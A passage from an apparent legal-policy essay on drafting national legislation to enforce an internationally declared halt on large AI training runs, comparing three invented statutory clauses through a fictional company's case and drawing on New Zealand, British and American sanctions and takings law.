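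Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's general approach to safety badly inadequate. Congress had passed none of the plan by early December.

### What parliament has to settle first

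A sanctions listing only adds a name to an existing prohibition. A halt would apply to everyone engaged in a certain activity, so the law would have to define that activity before the halt is declared. Otherwise, companies will keep training AI models while the government writes the definition.

The statute has to define a training run and specify how to count its operations. A company could otherwise evade the limit by splitting one run into ten and combining the results, so the count should include earlier training of the same model and work spread over several sites. The law could adopt the declaring body's limit as it changes, which would be quick, but a decision abroad could then make a run illegal overnight. A safer draft would adopt later reductions only down to a floor that parliament has approved.

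The ban should cover data centre operators as well as developers, since operators can physically turn the machines off. It should apply to a country's own companies abroad, or they will rent computers elsewhere. It should also explicitly include unpaid work. New Zealand's Iran regulations define doing business as being involved in a supply of goods or services in any way, "even if not for reward", and a similar phrase would cover a volunteer group training a model together.

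Hospitals and businesses will want to keep using existing models, and a training ban need not stop them. A company also needs permission to save its work and shut down safely. Research on making AI safer is harder to exempt, because a company could describe almost any training as safety research, so a regulator should approve each project in advance. If the law exempted the government's own laboratories, or private ones with a military contract, the halt could leave out some of the largest training runs.

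Under New Zealand's regulations, a customs officer who detains goods from an unregistered trader must notify the people concerned as soon as is reasonably practicable. If the notice fails to arrive, the detention remains valid as long as the officer took reasonable steps to give it. An AI halt could work the same way, with every large data centre keeping a contact on duty at all hours. The halt would bind a company even if its contact didn't answer, but an engineer who hadn't heard about it would have a defence.

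New Zealand's maximum fine would be too small to deter a large laboratory, so the fine for breaking a halt could be a multiple of what the training run cost. The older text of the American section 5, from before Congress raised the fines, also made property involved in a violation forfeit to the government, which for a secret training run could mean the chips. The law would also need to deal with the unfinished model, perhaps by making the company hand the model's weights to the regulator until a court decides.

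A company should be able to quickly ask a judge whether its run is really above the limit and whether the declaration is genuine. The regulator will need records to answer the first question, so the duty to log computing use has to begin before any halt.

Sanctions law rarely provides for compensation, because a frozen account still belongs to its owner. A halted company would lose time while still paying for buildings, staff and increasingly outdated chips. In the United States, it might argue that the government had taken its property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which concerned a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court declined to treat every temporary ban as a taking and told courts to weigh the circumstances. A short halt would therefore probably not require payment, but one with no end date might. A statute could offer limited help with unavoidable costs but exclude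 lost profits, which would be enormous and hard to prove.

The prohibition should end when the declaration does. New Zealand's Iran regulations do this for later UN designations by covering only those that have "not ceased to have effect". The statute should also bring the prohibition back if the declaring body restores the halt. Australia's sanctions regulations lack such a rule, which left a 75-day gap before the restored UN sanctions on Iran took effect there.

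### One clause in three versions

The three clauses below are invented for illustration. A "covered training run" is a training run above the limit, and a "declaring body" is the Security Council or a treaty body listed in the schedule.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Direct reference | No person may start or continue a covered training run while a halt declaration is in force. A declaration is in force from the time the declaring body publishes it until that body ends it or its stated term runs out. |
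| Ministerial order | If a declaring body has published a halt declaration, the Minister may by order prohibit any person from starting or continuing a covered training run. The order takes effect when the Minister publishes it and ends with the declaration. |
| Interim order | If the Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a declaring body has published a halt declaration, the Minister must within six hours prohibit any person from starting or continuing a covered training run. The order lapses after 28 days unless parliament approves it. |

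Suppose that Ostrel Labs, a fictional company in a country on British time, is training a model on 100,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about as many as a 2022 Nvidia H100 performs in practice. Together, the chips perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just under seven hours. The Security Council declares a halt at 9 pm local time on a Saturday.

Under direct reference, Ostrel has to stop at 9 pm, and the only delay is the time it takes to tell the company. The regulator rings the company's contact at 9:20, and the engineers save their work and shut down.

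The ministerial order works only if the minister is available and willing to sign. When the Iran sanctions returned on a Sunday in 2025, a British minister signed the regulations on Monday and they took effect on Wednesday. On that timetable, Ostrel could lawfully train for another 75 hours, long enough to perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit, and perhaps to finish the run.

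With the interim order, the ban begins by 3 am on Sunday, when Ostrel has performed slightly less than 10<sup>24</sup> further operations. The six hours are realistic only if the text is ready and somebody on duty can sign it. New Zealand's Iran regulations let the country's top foreign affairs official make certain decisions about banned goods by signing and dating a document. A halt law could likewise let a senior official sign if no minister is available.

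### A disputed declaration

Suppose that on Sunday two governments call the declaration void, claiming that the declaring body broke its own voting rules. Under direct reference, Ostrel has to work out who is right. If it stops and the declaration is void, it loses days of work for no legal reason, but if it carries on and the declaration is valid, its managers have committed a crime. A bank in this position would usually hold the money, but Ostrel has much more to lose by waiting.

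Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by letting the foreign minister certify that a declaration is in force. British courts already treat a Foreign Office certificate as conclusive on whether a country counts as a state for immunity purposes. But in a dispute everyone would wait for the minister's certificate, which would make the clause less automatic. A better rule might be that the ban applies at once unless the minister certifies that it does not.

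Under the ministerial version, the government can take sides by signing or declining to sign. A government that dislikes the halt can use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing. If the minister does sign, Ostrel can still argue in court that she had no power to do so, because the clause requires a real declaration and there was none.

The interim version deals with this best because it requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a declaration exists. The order stands even if the declaration later proves void, and a mistaken halt in Ostrel lasts at most 28 days, by which time parliament can look at the dispute and decide. But the clause should also set out what happens if parliament approves the order and a court later finds the declaration void, since members may have wanted a national halt in any case or may only have meant to honour an international duty.

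### Ostrel goes to court

On Monday Ostrel asks a judge to suspend the ban. Under direct reference no minister has made a decision that Ostrel could challenge, so it has to challenge the act itself or argue that its run is below the limit. British judges cannot strike down an act of parliament, but an American judge can strike down an act of Congress and would ask whether this one had let a foreign body make American law. The automatic clause is therefore probably the hardest version to challenge in Britain and the easiest in the United States.

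A judge could suspend either kind of order more easily. Ostrel would argue that each day of delay does lasting damage, and the government would argue that a finished model cannot be untrained. Parliament should guide the judge, for example by requiring a hearing within a week and keeping the ban in force until then. If a court finds a mistake in the order, Parliament should also let it leave the ban in place for a fixed time while the government corrects the mistake. The EU court could do that in *Kadi*, but the British Supreme Court refused to in *Ahmed*.

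The interim order would often lapse or go to parliament before a full trial. Parliament's approval would help the government, but British courts can quash an order even after both Houses have voted for it. Ostrel could still argue that the minister went beyond the act or that the ban was out of proportion to the danger.

In the United States, Ostrel would probably also claim free speech protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download. A law against large training runs should be easier to defend than a law against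 publishing the resulting weights, because it restricts the use of machines before there is anything to publish. All three clauses let Ostrel publish its finished models, so a halt would not stop other people from downloading them and continuing to train them in runs below the limit.
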